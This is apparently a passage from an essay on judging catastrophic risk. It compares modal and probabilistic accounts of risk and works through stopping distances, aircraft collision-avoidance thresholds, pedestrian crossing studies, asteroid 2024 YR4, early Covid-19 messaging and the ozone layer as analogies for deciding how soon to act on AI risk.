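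On both accounts, small risks also cannot add up to a large one. The closest or most normal world in which either of two things happens is the closest or most normal world for one of them, so the risk of "either" is never higher than the larger of the two risks. O'Sullivan and Mace give the example of a city council considering a marathon. About one runner in 100,000 dies of cardiac arrest during or just after a race, so with 10,000 runners the chance of at least one death is about 10%. Each runner's death would be abnormal given what that runner knows, so the normic risk of any death is low. That low normic risk would be a poor basis for deciding whether to buy defibrillators.

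As with the runners, the modal and normic accounts imply that the risk of a nuclear war over 80 years would be no higher than the risk in the riskiest single year, so risk would not accumulate over time.

Ebert and colleagues see some merit in this feature, because people do reason this way. Someone worried about being late for work may feel reassured on hearing that a breakdown is unlikely and so is a traffic jam. Regulators assess risks one at a time and ignore those below a certain threshold, and courts apply the standard of proof separately to each element of a crime. Hirvelä and Paterson answer that saving effort can be a good practical reason to ignore small risks, but the risks still add up. Their answer is right for catastrophes, which may have many possible causes.

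### Counting all the worlds

Hirvelä and Paterson try to keep what is right in Pritchard's view without these results. They count every possible world in which the event happens, and give more weight to the worlds that are more similar to the actual one:

risk of an event = total similarity of the worlds where it happens ÷ total similarity of all the worlds

Their worked example has five worlds. The actual world has a similarity of 1, and the others have 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, for a total of 3. An event that happens in the two worlds with a similarity of 0.7 has a risk of 1.4 ÷ 3, or 0.47. An event that happens in the two least similar worlds has a risk of only 0.6 ÷ 3, or 0.20, although it also happens in two of the five worlds. An event that happens only in the actual world has a risk of 0.33, well below the maximum of 1.

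On this theory, risks add up, a true statement need not carry the maximum risk, and the first lottery bomb is riskier than the other two. The numbers follow the ordinary rules of probability, but Hirvelä and Paterson say their theory differs from the probabilistic account by requiring closer worlds to have more weight.

That requirement also creates two problems. Pritchard's example already supplies the odds, so someone who scores the lottery bomb higher because it is modally closer is open to the argument about 100 and 110 deaths. The weights also depend on which world is actual, which people facing a decision do not fully know. Hirvelä and Paterson accept that if the horse, the team and the Queen are in fact about to set off the second bomb, it is the riskier one. Grossi (2025) points out a similar oddity in *Are all truths maximally risky?* If a die in fact lands on 1, a bet that loses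 on 1 counts as having been slightly riskier than a bet that loses on any other number.

Grossi prefers to keep the original modal account and accept that all truths are maximally risky. He treats risk as the opposite of safety. If somebody shoots a man, the man was not safe from being shot, however good his reasons for feeling safe. Grossi also imagines John, who doesn't know that nuclear waste is buried in his garden. The radiation would kill anyone who lived there for a month, and John has been there longer. He seems to be at high risk of dying, whatever his evidence. Grossi asks how the risk of there being waste in the garden could be low if the risk of its killing John is high.

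He thinks there are two notions of risk, one modal and one probabilistic, and he does not ask anyone to give up the probabilistic one. In his view, the modal notion seems absurd only when people confuse it with the probabilistic one or with risk relative to evidence.

### Which notion should guide decisions about catastrophes?

Grossi's case for a second notion of risk is reasonable. After a crash, investigators may say that the passengers were in danger from the moment the driver fell asleep, regardless of what the passengers knew. But only someone who already has the facts can state this kind of risk with confidence. When John decides whether to test his soil, he can use only the evidence he has.

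O'Sullivan and Mace recommend each of the three notions for different cases. They recommend normic risk for one person's everyday decisions, since few people can find or calculate the relevant probabilities. They recommend probability for decisions that affect many people, like the council's, and modal risk for cases such as an undetected asteroid on course for the Earth.

A catastrophe affects many people, so on their scheme the probabilistic account applies. Normic risk leaves out the way separate causes add up. They add up for AI too, even though nobody has figures like the council's on runners, so the lack of figures does not make the case for normic risk just as strong here. The KTH manuscript adds that ranking a catastrophe by closeness or normality takes more knowledge than estimating its probability, because it requires comparing the catastrophe with other possibilities. A rough range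 for the probability is enough for many decisions.

Modal closeness is still useful as evidence about probability. A disaster that one mistake could cause is usually more probable than one that would require four independent safeguards to fail. For the same reason, a near miss should raise people's estimates of a disaster's probability. Di Yang goes further, arguing that modal accounts of luck, a related notion, ultimately reduce to probability. Even if that is too strong, people who say that a lot would have to change before AI could cause a catastrophe still need to say how likely those changes are.

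The undetected asteroid also shows why people should not be content with a risk that is low relative to poor evidence. The risk from it may be tiny given what astronomers know before they look, but looking could raise that risk to near certainty while there is still time to act. The passenger in the back of the car has the same reason to check that the driver is awake.

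## How close is too close to stop?

Waking a sleeping driver helps only if the car still has room to stop before the edge, so distance does matter here. How much room it needs depends on its speed, its brakes and the driver's reaction time.

A car covers ground in two stages while it stops. The driver first has to notice the danger and press the brake, and during this reaction time t the car carries on at its full speed v and covers v·t. The brakes then reduce the speed by a every second, so the car needs v/a seconds to come to rest. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers v/2 × v/a, which is v²/(2a). Adding the two stages gives:

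stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

Suppose a car is doing 30 metres per second (67 miles an hour), the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. The car covers 45 metres before the brakes act and 64 metres afterwards, or 109 metres in all. If the edge is 500 metres away, the driver has about 13 seconds to start reacting.

The point of no return is the moment after which no available action prevents the harm. For this driver it comes 109 metres before the edge. If he has not begun to react by then, the car will go over, even though it still has 3.6 seconds of level road ahead and everyone inside is unhurt. A driver who already had his foot on the brake could wait until 64 metres, so the point of no return depends on the driver as well as the car.

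The driver of a faster car has to react much farther from the edge. At 60 metres per second the stopping distance is 347 metres, more than three times the distance at 30, because the braking part grows with the square of the speed. The car would reach the edge in half the time, but the driver's time to start reacting would fall by four fifths, from 13 seconds to 2.5. Weak brakes have a similar effect. If they slowed the car by only 1 metre per second every second, a car doing 30 would need 495 of its 500 metres to stop, and the driver would have to react almost at once.

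The car in the original analogy is in a much better position. At 30 miles an hour it needs only about 33 metres to stop, so its driver can wait for more than 57 of the 60 seconds before braking. The car is in danger if nobody brakes, but with ordinary brakes the driver has no reason to hurry. Anyone who uses the analogy to argue that people must act on AI now also has to argue that AI would take a long time to stop.

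### Two aircraft ten miles apart

Two jets flying towards each other can be miles apart and still have less than a minute to avoid a collision. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) warns airline pilots of other aircraft and, if necessary, tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires it on airliners with more than 30 seats. In its booklet on the system, the FAA traces work on collision avoidance to 1956, when two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon.

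TCAS relies mainly on time. It measures the distance to the other aircraft several times in succession, works out how fast the gap is closing, and divides one by the other:

seconds to closest approach = distance in nautical miles ÷ closing speed in knots × 3,600

Engineers divide the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed and call the result tau, the time left before the aircraft would meet if that speed held. Two aircraft 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 1,000 knots (nautical miles per hour) have 36 seconds. Two aircraft 2 nautical miles apart and closing at 100 knots have 72 seconds, twice as long, although they are one-fifth as far apart.

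TCAS gives a traffic advisory, which helps the pilot look for the other aircraft, and a resolution advisory, which recommends a manoeuvre. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, it gives the first when tau falls to 48 seconds and the second at 35 seconds. Suppose both pairs in the example are flying level at the same height in that range. By tau alone, the pilots 10 miles apart have already had a traffic advisory and are one second from being told to climb or descend, while the pilots 2 miles apart are not yet due any alert.

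The 35-second threshold leaves about four seconds to spare if the two aircraft start at the same height and only one of them manoeuvres. TCAS's designers assume that the pilot starts the manoeuvre within five seconds and builds up to a climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute. At these altitudes the system aims for 600 feet of vertical separation, which takes about 31 seconds to reach, including the reaction time.

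Below 2,350 feet, the resolution advisory comes only 15 seconds before closest approach. By the same arithmetic, one aircraft moving alone can gain about 210 feet of separation in that time, less than the 300 feet TCAS aims for at those altitudes. A longer threshold would give more protection but also more unnecessary alerts. The FAA reports that some collision avoidance systems of the late 1960s and early 1970s worked properly in staged encounters. The FAA and the airlines still rejected them, because they would have raised so many unnecessary alarms near busy airports that crews would have stopped trusting them.

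In the FAA's safety study, TCAS cut the number of near mid-air collisions by more than nine tenths, though it also caused a few. That result depends on pilots following its advisories. Before the collision over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002, pilots manoeuvred in the opposite direction to the advisory and so used up the time the warning had given them.

### Why TCAS also has a minimum distance

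Time to closest approach, or tau, can be misleadingly long when two aircraft are very close together. Suppose they are half a nautical mile apart on almost parallel courses, closing at 20 knots. Tau is 90 seconds, so a system that used only tau would give no warning. If one aircraft then turned towards the other and the closing speed rose to 200 knots, they would have 9 seconds.

TCAS therefore uses a modified measure that also triggers an alert at a fixed distance, however slowly the aircraft are closing. At long range and high closing speeds, the modified measure gives almost the same result as tau. At short range and low closing speeds it brings alerts forward, so in practice the pilots 2 miles apart would already have had a traffic advisory, though not yet an instruction to climb or descend. FAA figures for three of the altitude bands show how the two thresholds vary:

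| Altitude of own aircraft | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 feet above ground | 25 seconds or 0.33 nautical miles | 15 seconds or 0.20 nautical miles |
| 5,000–10,000 feet | 40 seconds or 0.75 nautical miles | 25 seconds or 0.55 nautical miles |
| 20,000–42,000 feet | 48 seconds or 1.30 nautical miles | 35 seconds or 1.10 nautical miles |

TCAS applies similar tests to the difference in height, and it gives an alert only when an aircraft meets both the horizontal and the vertical test.

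How near a hazard is does matter, because dividing distance by speed gives the right time only if the speed stays the same, and a shorter distance leaves less warning of a change. The error can be large even when the speed changes gradually. If a car is 500 metres from a cliff and moving at 5 metres per second, dividing distance by speed gives 100 seconds. But if it gains 2 metres per second every second, it arrives in 20 seconds, moving at 45 metres per second. An estimate of the time left therefore needs to allow for the speed the hazard could soon reach. Where nobody can say what that speed is, keeping a minimum distance is a sensible precaution.

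### States with no way out

A driver on a straight road has one way to avoid the edge, which is to brake. Most vehicles have more options, and roboticists have a general way of describing the point at which all of them have run out. Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, defined such a state as one from which a robot will eventually collide with something, no matter what path it follows. A robot's state includes its speed and direction as well as its position, so two robots on the same spot can differ in whether they are in an inevitable collision state. In symbols:

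x is an inevitable collision state if, for every path η that the robot could follow from x, there is a point s on the path at which η(s) is a collision

A catastrophe is still avoidable if there is at least one way out. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) applies the same test to aircraft flying near mountains, and defines a state as safe if the aircraft can follow at least one path that never hits anything. The pilot may not find or take that path, so the definition covers whether a collision can still be prevented, but not how likely anyone is to prevent it.

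LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, two metres from a large wall. At low speeds, he explains, a collision is inevitable only when the vehicle is almost touching the obstacle, but the distance at which it becomes inevitable grows with the square of the speed, as the stopping distance formula implies.

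In his other example, a small aeroplane flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. It cannot stop in mid-air, and once it is inside, there may be no manoeuvre that keeps it from eventually hitting a wall. The point of no return is then at the mouth of the cave, or earlier if the plane is already unable to turn away. The crash may come much later, after the pilot has flown competently through open corridors. For a hazard like this, the nearness of the harm is a very poor guide to whether anyone can still prevent it.

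A vehicle can be trapped and still avoid a collision. LaValle gives the example of a car that has driven into a dead-end alley and cannot reverse, but can stand still. A plane in flight doesn't have that option, so whether stopping is safe matters as much as whether it is possible.

Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, derived three requirements for a robot that must never enter an inevitable collision state. Two of these are that it allow for its own dynamics, such as its braking distance, and for how other objects will move. If an obstacle is approaching at speed w, the braking distance v²/(2a) becomes (v + w)²/(2a), because the robot has to stop and then back away as fast as the obstacle is coming. With the brakes assumed above, a car travelling at 30 metres per second would need 114 metres instead of 64 if the obstacle were approaching at 10 metres per second.

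The remaining requirement is to look far enough ahead. A robot that checks only the next few seconds may choose a path that is clear for that time but then leads to a certain collision. On a road where nothing else moves, looking ahead for the time the vehicle takes to stop is enough. On Bengio's foggy mountain road, a driver who can see 60 metres, with the reaction time and brakes assumed earlier, can stop within that distance only at speeds below about 20 metres per second, or 45 miles an hour. If he drives faster, he may already have passed the point of no return for something he cannot yet see.

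Fraichard found that working robots broke these requirements. Several robot museum guides, for example, treated moving visitors as if they were standing still. The robots had nevertheless run in crowds for long periods without noticeable trouble. Fraichard conjectured that this was only because the visitors kept out of their way.

LaValle writes that there is no practical way to tell accurately whether a state makes a collision inevitable, and that more momentum and more obstacles make the problem worse. It is easier to tell in hindsight, when recordings show where the surrounding vehicles went, which the driver could only guess at the time. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) describes a method for finding the moment at which a collision became unavoidable. A computer takes the recorded paths of the surrounding vehicles, assumes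 that they would not have reacted, and searches for any path that would have let the car escape.

Allowing for everything that might happen does not solve the problem either. In an article on self-driving cars, Fraichard explains that if a car's planner marks every place another vehicle could reach, the marked areas soon cover the whole road and leave no safe path. If it uses probabilities instead, it can make a collision less likely but cannot rule one out. He proposes to "guarantee less" by ensuring that the car will be at rest if a collision happens. A car can meet this guarantee with much less knowledge of the future, and if every vehicle met it, there would be no collisions.

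### Do people judge by distance or by time?

Pedestrians face a version of this problem whenever they cross a road without a signal. Someone who needs six seconds to cross should wait if the next car will arrive sooner than that. A car 60 metres away will arrive in 7.2 seconds at 30 kilometres an hour but in 3.1 seconds at 70, so a person who judges by distance alone will be safe only if the car is slow.

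*Crossing roads safely* (Oxley, Ihsen and colleagues, 2005) reports two experiments on a simulated road with people aged 30 to 45, 60 to 69 and over 75. All three groups chose gaps in traffic mainly by how far away the vehicle was, and less by when it would arrive. Those over 75 seemed able to take in both distance and speed when they had enough time, but many still chose gaps that were too short.

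Time pressure affects how people judge whether it is safe to cross a street. Lobjois and Cavallo (2007), in *Age-related differences in street-crossing decisions*, ran two experiments in which people said whether they could cross but did not actually cross. When the time to decide was limited, people of all ages accepted shorter time gaps in front of faster cars. They turned down many safe chances to cross in front of slow cars and made many unsafe decisions about fast ones. Without the limit, young people chose the same time gap at every speed, while older people still accepted shorter gaps as the speed rose.

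Choosing a short gap matters only if people can't make up for it by walking faster or setting off sooner. In *The effects of aging on street-crossing behavior*, a follow-up in which participants had to cross, older people set off sooner and chose longer gaps on average than younger people, apparently to compensate for walking more slowly.

Later experiments measured how often these decisions would have ended in a collision. Wilmut and Purcell (2021), in *Why Are Older Adults More at Risk as Pedestrians?*, reviewed 60 papers on older pedestrians. In one of the experiments they cover, which Dommes and Cavallo published in 2011, 60 people walked across a simulated two-lane street with cars coming at between 30 and 70 kilometres an hour:

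| Age | Number of people | Collisions at 30 km/h | Collisions at 70 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 | 20 | Under 2% | Under 2% |
| 61–71 | 21 | Under 1% | 20% |
| 72–83 | 19 | Under 1% | 30% |

The older groups handled slow traffic as well as the young did, but made mistakes when it was fast. These groups were small, however, and the pattern does not always appear. In a 2013 experiment by Dommes and colleagues, 51 people pressed a button when they would have crossed. The oldest group's collision rate in the far lane was about 5% whether the cars were travelling at 40 or 60 kilometres an hour.

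The experiments also leave it unclear why speed misleads people. Petzoldt (2014) points out that people may be judging by distance instead of time, or trying to judge time and getting it wrong. The 2011 experiment gives some support to the second explanation, because its oldest participants overestimated how long a fast car would take to arrive. The car's appearance may contribute, because a faster car with the same time to arrival is further away, so its image in the eye is smaller and grows more slowly.

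Someone who judges a hazard by distance alone needs to learn to ask about speed, whereas someone who misjudges the time left needs a better measurement of it, such as the one TCAS gives a pilot. Both problems can occur with larger hazards. A person may ignore the speed of AI progress, or may consider it and get it wrong, and telling the second person that speed matters will not help.

People seem to do better when they can decide in advance. Wilmut and Purcell also describe a study of 377 pedestrians in Turkey who could either cross the road or use a footbridge. Where the speed limit was 50 kilometres an hour, 16% used the bridge, and where it was 70, 84% did. The roads may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the finding that young people allowed for speed when they weren't hurried. People who think about AI usually have more than a few seconds, so these experiments don't prove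 that they neglect its speed. But the experiments do show that people readily judge by distance even when they can see how fast something is approaching.

### Time left minus time needed

Drivers, pilots and pedestrians all need to compare the time they have with the time they need:

margin = time left before the harm − time needed to notice, decide and act

A hazard reaches its point of no return when the margin, the time left minus the time needed to avert it, falls to zero. The car travelling at 30 metres per second, 500 metres from the edge, has 16.7 seconds left and needs 3.6, so its margin is about 13 seconds. The pilots are 36 seconds from closest approach and need about 31 seconds to gain 600 feet, so their margin is about 5 seconds.

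An action can sometimes start when less time is left than the action takes. Braking to a stop from 30 metres per second takes 4.3 seconds, but the driver can start about 2.1 seconds before the car would have reached the edge at its original speed, because braking slows the car throughout. If an action has no effect until it is finished, all of the time it takes must be available. A crew that needs an hour to put up a barrier at the edge has to start at least an hour before the car arrives.

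When many people are involved, noticing a hazard and deciding to act are often the slowest parts of stopping. Suppose the passengers on Russell's bus insisted on a vote before the driver could brake, and the vote took ten seconds. At 30 metres per second, the bus would travel 300 metres during the vote. With the same brakes as the car, it would need 409 metres to stop instead of 109, and from 500 metres away the margin would shrink from 13 seconds to 3. Agreeing beforehand on when to brake would save those ten seconds without slowing the bus. For AI, the equivalent figures would have to come from cases such as developers' reactions to incidents in 2026, and from how long governments take to reach agreement.

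The time left and the time needed are usually both uncertain, so the average margin between them can mislead. Suppose a catastrophe is equally likely to arrive in 5 years or in 25, and preventing it would take 10 years. There is a 50% chance that it is already too late, even though the average time left is 15 years, 5 more than needed. The probability of failing to stop in time, one of the three probabilities that make up the risk, is therefore at least 50%. It is higher if people might not stop even when they have time.

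## When does a hazard stay on its present path?

The driver 500 metres from the edge has 13 seconds to react only if the car keeps its speed and direction. Every estimate of a future risk, or of the time left to prevent it, also depends on an assumption about where the hazard is going. Some of these assumptions have proved right and others wrong. An asteroid, an epidemic, the thinning of the ozone layer and a predicted famine that never came help to show when to trust a projection, because something different drove each of them.

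### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. The centres that check new asteroids for possible impacts found almost immediately that it could hit Earth on 22 December 2032 (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*). The asteroid is about 60 metres across, which is large enough to devastate a local area but not to threaten the whole planet.

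Over seven weeks the estimated probability of an impact rose about thirtyfold, and then it collapsed in five days. Most of the figures below come from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) and IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), the closing notice of the International Asteroid Warning Network:

| Date | Probability of Earth impact in 2032 |
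|---|---|
| 30 December 2024 | 0.1% |
| 21 January 2025 | about 0.5% |
| 27 January | 1.2% |
| 6 February | 2.3% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 23 February | 0.004% |

The peak was the highest impact probability NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The European Space Agency calculated a slightly lower peak of 2.8% (ESA, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*, 2025). On 8 March, the agency formally ruled out an impact in 2032 (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action*, 2025).

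The asteroid did not change course during these weeks. Astronomers never know an orbit exactly, because their measurements fit a range of slightly different orbits. Those orbits put the asteroid at different places on the day in question, and together the places form a long, thin strip in space. The probability of an impact is roughly the share of the strip that the Earth covers, with more weight on the likelier places. If the likelihood along the strip follows a bell curve, then

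probability of impact ≈ w ÷ (σ√(2π)) × exp(−d²/(2σ²))

Here d is the distance between the Earth and the most likely place on the strip, and w is the width of the Earth as a target. The standard deviation, σ (sigma), measures how spread out the places are. The Earth's gravity pulls in objects that would otherwise narrowly miss, so for this asteroid w is about 16,700 km, although the Earth is only 12,700 km across.

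New measurements shorten the strip, which makes σ smaller, and this has two opposite effects. As long as the Earth is still well inside the strip, it covers a larger share of what is left, and the probability rises. Once σ is smaller than d, the Earth is out towards the end of the strip, and the exponential term drives the probability down very fast. Astronomers now know that 2024 YR4 will pass about 280,000 km from the Earth. With d fixed at that distance, the formula gives:

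| Standard deviation (σ) | Probability of impact |
|---|---|
| 1,120,000 km | 0.58% |
| 560,000 km | 1.05% |
| 280,000 km | 1.44% |
| 140,000 km | 0.64% |
| 70,000 km | 0.003% |

The real peak was higher because the best estimate of d was still wrong. On 18 February, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) calculated that the asteroid would most likely pass 123,000 km away, with a standard deviation of about 153,000 km. With those numbers, the formula gives an impact probability of 3.2%, close to the official 3.1%. After one more night of observations, the estimated distance was 199,000 km and the standard deviation 126,000 km, which give 1.5%, the same as NASA's figure for that day.

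The date of the collapse depended on the Moon and on telescope size. A full moon had prevented observations for about a week, and by the time the sky was dark again, the asteroid was so faint that only some of the largest ground-based telescopes could measure it. Micheli and colleagues credit their observations in the second half of February with removing the threat.

Projecting the published impact probability of 2024 YR4, and not its orbit, would have given a badly wrong forecast. Between 21 January and 18 February the probability doubled about every eleven days, and at that pace it would have reached 100% by the middle of April. Richard Moissl of ESA told CBS News that the probability was rising even though nothing had truly changed. In early February, two weeks before the peak, Farnocchia simulated how later observations might change the figure (*Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, JPL slides,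 2025). He expected it to fall below 0.1%, with a worst case above 20%.

He could expect the estimate to fall because an impact was already unlikely. If the chance of an impact really is 1%, the estimate will eventually fall to zero in 99 cases out of 100 and rise to 100% in the other. The likely small fall offsets the unlikely large rise, so the average change is zero.

The warning was not a mistake either. Farnocchia notes that an asteroid of this size hits the Earth about once in 5,000 years, so one with a 1% chance of hitting should turn up about once in 50 years. Over 5,000 years, astronomers would issue about a hundred such warnings, and one would come true. Astronomers had also agreed in advance to issue a warning for any object larger than about ten metres once its impact probability passed 1%, so nobody had to debate afterwards whether the danger justified an announcement. When this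 asteroid reached 0.5%, the three centres that calculate impact probabilities compared their methods and agreed to report crossing the 1% threshold at the same time.

The estimated chance of a lunar impact then rose and fell in the same way. NASA put it at 0.8% in mid-February 2025 and at 4.3% after the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid that May. Webb found the asteroid again in February 2026, when it was too faint for any other telescope. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) calculate that it will miss the Moon's centre by 22,900 km, plus or minus 800 km. NASA stresses that the change came from better precision, not a shift in the orbit. In the latest analysis, *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, Farnocchia (2026) repeats that the asteroid cannot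 hit the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

Gravity keeps an asteroid on its path, and physicists understand gravity very well. When Webb found 2024 YR4 after eight months out of sight, the asteroid was within half a standard deviation of where astronomers had predicted. De Wit and colleagues also found that the slight push from the heat it gives off would add only about 5% to the uncertainty in the forecast for 2032. P(stay) is therefore almost exactly 1 unless somebody deflects the asteroid, and the uncertainty is all about which path it is on. AI is different because the people who build it take notice of forecasts.

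### Covid-19 in early 2020

The path of an epidemic depends on how people behave, but a virus can spread a long way before they change their behaviour. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published regular summaries of the COVID-19 outbreak from January 2020. In an early summary, it called the immediate health risk to the American public low and expected some limited person-to-person spread to continue. Soon afterwards, it described the virus as a very serious public health threat but still rated the immediate risk low. In another summary from those weeks, the CDC said that the virus would probably spread between people in the United States too, but again rated the immediate risk low.

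By 20 February the agency's *Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Summary* described the potential threat to the country as high and the immediate risk as low for the general public, "who are unlikely to be exposed to this virus".

These two statements are compatible. The immediate risk is close to what this report calls a hazard rate, in this case an average American's chance of catching the virus in the next few days. In late January the United States had five confirmed cases among some 330 million people. Even if the true number was a hundred times higher, hardly anyone would meet an infected person that week. The potential threat concerned the months ahead, and the outbreak in China already showed what could happen.

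However, the statements did not specify a period, so a reader could not tell whether "at this time" meant a week or a season. They also attributed the low risk to low exposure, which a growing epidemic would increase. By the end of March the United States had confirmed more than 160,000 cases, about fifteen doublings from the five cases in January. That is roughly one doubling every four days, although wider testing accounts for part of the rise.

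The low rating also rested on weak evidence. US laboratories ran very few tests in February, partly because the CDC's first test kits were faulty, so the low case count could have missed many infections. CDC researchers later concluded that limited spread within the country had begun in late January or early February. The rating was probably still right for most people, but nobody could have known this from the number of confirmed cases.

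The press mostly repeated the reassuring half of the CDC's message. Contemporary Clinic's *CDC Confirms Additional Coronavirus Cases, Says Threat to US is Low* dropped the word "immediate" and replaced "risk" with "threat", the CDC's word for the more serious danger. Axios' *Americans still have low risk of coronavirus infection, CDC says* (2020) quoted an expert who called flu the bigger risk to Americans at that moment, but reported further down that a pandemic was possible. On 3 March, ContagionLive's *CDC Prepares For Local US Coronavirus Transmission* (2020) reported that the CDC had become more concerned but still called the present risk low. Sixteen days later, California ordered its residents to stay at home. Someone who read only the headlines would have had little reason to prepare, though headlines don't show what readers believed.

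The CDC could have avoided much of this by saying what period each risk estimate covered. For example, it could have said that the risk of infection was low for the coming week but might be high within two months if the virus spread as it had in Wuhan. It could also have said which signs would show that this spread had begun.

Even people who know how fast an epidemic is growing tend to misjudge where it will lead. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, ran three online experiments with members of the American public in mid-March 2020. According to *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, which repeated the work with politics students, the participants learned how many people were infected and how long that number took to double. They then estimated how the number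 had changed over the preceding days and predicted how it would change over the next fifteen.

In the first experiment, participants treated the growth as largely linear. If there are 1,000 cases and the number doubles every three days, there will be 32,000 cases on day fifteen. Someone who assumes that the first three days' increase of 1,000 will repeat every three days will predict only 6,000.

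In the other two experiments, the researchers gave some participants simple help, such as extra steps in the arithmetic. Working out the total for day three, then day six, and so on, gives 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000. The help reduced the error, and people who received it supported social distancing more than those who did not. Lammers and colleagues measured what people said in an online survey, not what they later did. But their participants had been told the speed and still got the answer wrong, much like the older pedestrians who overestimated how long a fast car would take to reach them.

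The opposite mistake is to assume that the doubling will continue, since people may react to the virus in ways that slow its spread. In the United States, the number of new cases a day stopped growing in April because people stayed at home, some on government orders and some by choice. Projecting the earlier doubling forward was useful for a few weeks, but if confirmed cases had kept doubling every four days or so, everyone in the country would have been a confirmed case by the middle of May.

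### The ozone layer

Governments changed the path of ozone loss deliberately, and over decades instead of weeks. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs are harmless at ground level, but they drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up. Ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation, which causes sunburn and skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, so Molina and Rowland based their warning entirely on this mechanism and the amount of CFCs that industry was producing.

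The chemistry used to predict ozone loss was right but incomplete. It left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles in the extremely cold air over the pole, so computer models did not predict the loss that scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported in 1985. Much of the ozone above their stations was disappearing every spring. Estimates of the eventual global loss had been falling in the years just before the discovery.

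Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. At first it required them only to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century, which would not have stopped chlorine from building up. They tightened it in 1990 and again in 1992, when developed countries agreed to end production by 1996. Agreement was easier because fairly few companies made the gases and substitutes were being developed. The largest producer, DuPont, had opposed regulation for years but began to support international limits in 1986.

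Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues later simulated the path the world had left, in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009). They assumed that production of ozone-destroying gases had kept growing by 3% a year, which doubles it about every 23 years. In their model, the world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled in summer in the northern mid-latitudes. The actual ozone loss by 2020 was about 2 or 3% outside the polar regions.

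One result of the simulation shows the danger of judging this hazard by its present state. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone stays roughly constant until about 2053 and then falls to almost nothing within five years, because cooling there eventually sets off the same kind of reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. Measurements there in 2050 would have shown very little wrong.

The simulation gives the harm if the path continues, not the harm the treaty prevented. Newman and colleagues assume that nobody regulates the gases before 2065. In reality, people would probably have acted eventually as the damage became obvious, even without an agreement in 1987. How much harm the treaty prevented depends on when they would have acted, which an atmospheric model can't predict.

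Acting late would have done lasting harm, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for fifty to a hundred years. A hazard like this one takes several decades to subside after governments act. Chlorine over Antarctica kept rising until about 2000, thirteen years after governments signed the treaty. In their 2022 scientific assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

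### What does an averted harm show about the warning?

In the 1970s and 1980s, scientists warned about what would happen to the ozone layer if the production of ozone-depleting chemicals continued. It did not continue, and the loss of ozone is small enough that most people have never noticed it. Someone who looked only at the ozone layer's present state might conclude that the scientists had exaggerated. Theirs was a self-defeating warning, meaning one that leads people to prevent the harm it describes, so it later looks false.

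When people act on a warning and no harm follows, the absence of harm is weak evidence that the warning was wrong. Suppose a warning is as likely to be right as wrong. If it is right, the harm has a 90% chance of happening when nobody acts and a 5% chance when people do. If it is wrong, the chance is 1% either way. If people act and no harm follows, the probability that the warning was right falls only from 50% to 49%, because harm was unlikely whether or not the warning was right. If nobody had acted and no harm had followed, that probability would have fallen to 9%.

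By the same arithmetic, the absence of harm is no more evidence for a warning than against it, since anyone whose forecast fails can claim that the warning prevented the harm. But there is other evidence for the ozone warning. Scientists confirmed the reactions in laboratories and in the stratosphere, and they saw the amount of chlorine level off and then decline as production fell.

It also matters whether the forecaster stated the condition beforehand. On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that about 2.2 million Americans would die of Covid-19 if nobody took any measures or changed their behaviour, a case they described as unlikely. Critics later treated the figure as a failed prediction. Far fewer people died in that first wave, but this does not refute the estimate, because its condition was never met. Anyone who had forecast 2.2 million deaths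 without the condition would have been wrong.

People do not always respond to a warning by reducing the danger. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause the failure by leading customers to withdraw their money. A forecaster who relies on people to react therefore has to ask what they would do, as well as whether they would do anything.

### Ehrlich's famine

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich made one of the best-known failed forecasts of the twentieth century. He wrote that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over" and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any crash programmes started at that point. Famines in that decade, including those in Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Cambodia, killed people in the hundreds of thousands or low millions, and war, poverty and bad government were major causes.

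Ehrlich was roughly right about population growth. The world had about 3.5 billion people in 1968, and at the growth rate of the time, about 2% a year, that number would have doubled in 35 years. It took 43 years. Population grew almost as fast as he expected through the 1970s, but he was wrong about how much food those people would have, and the famine he forecast for that decade did not come.

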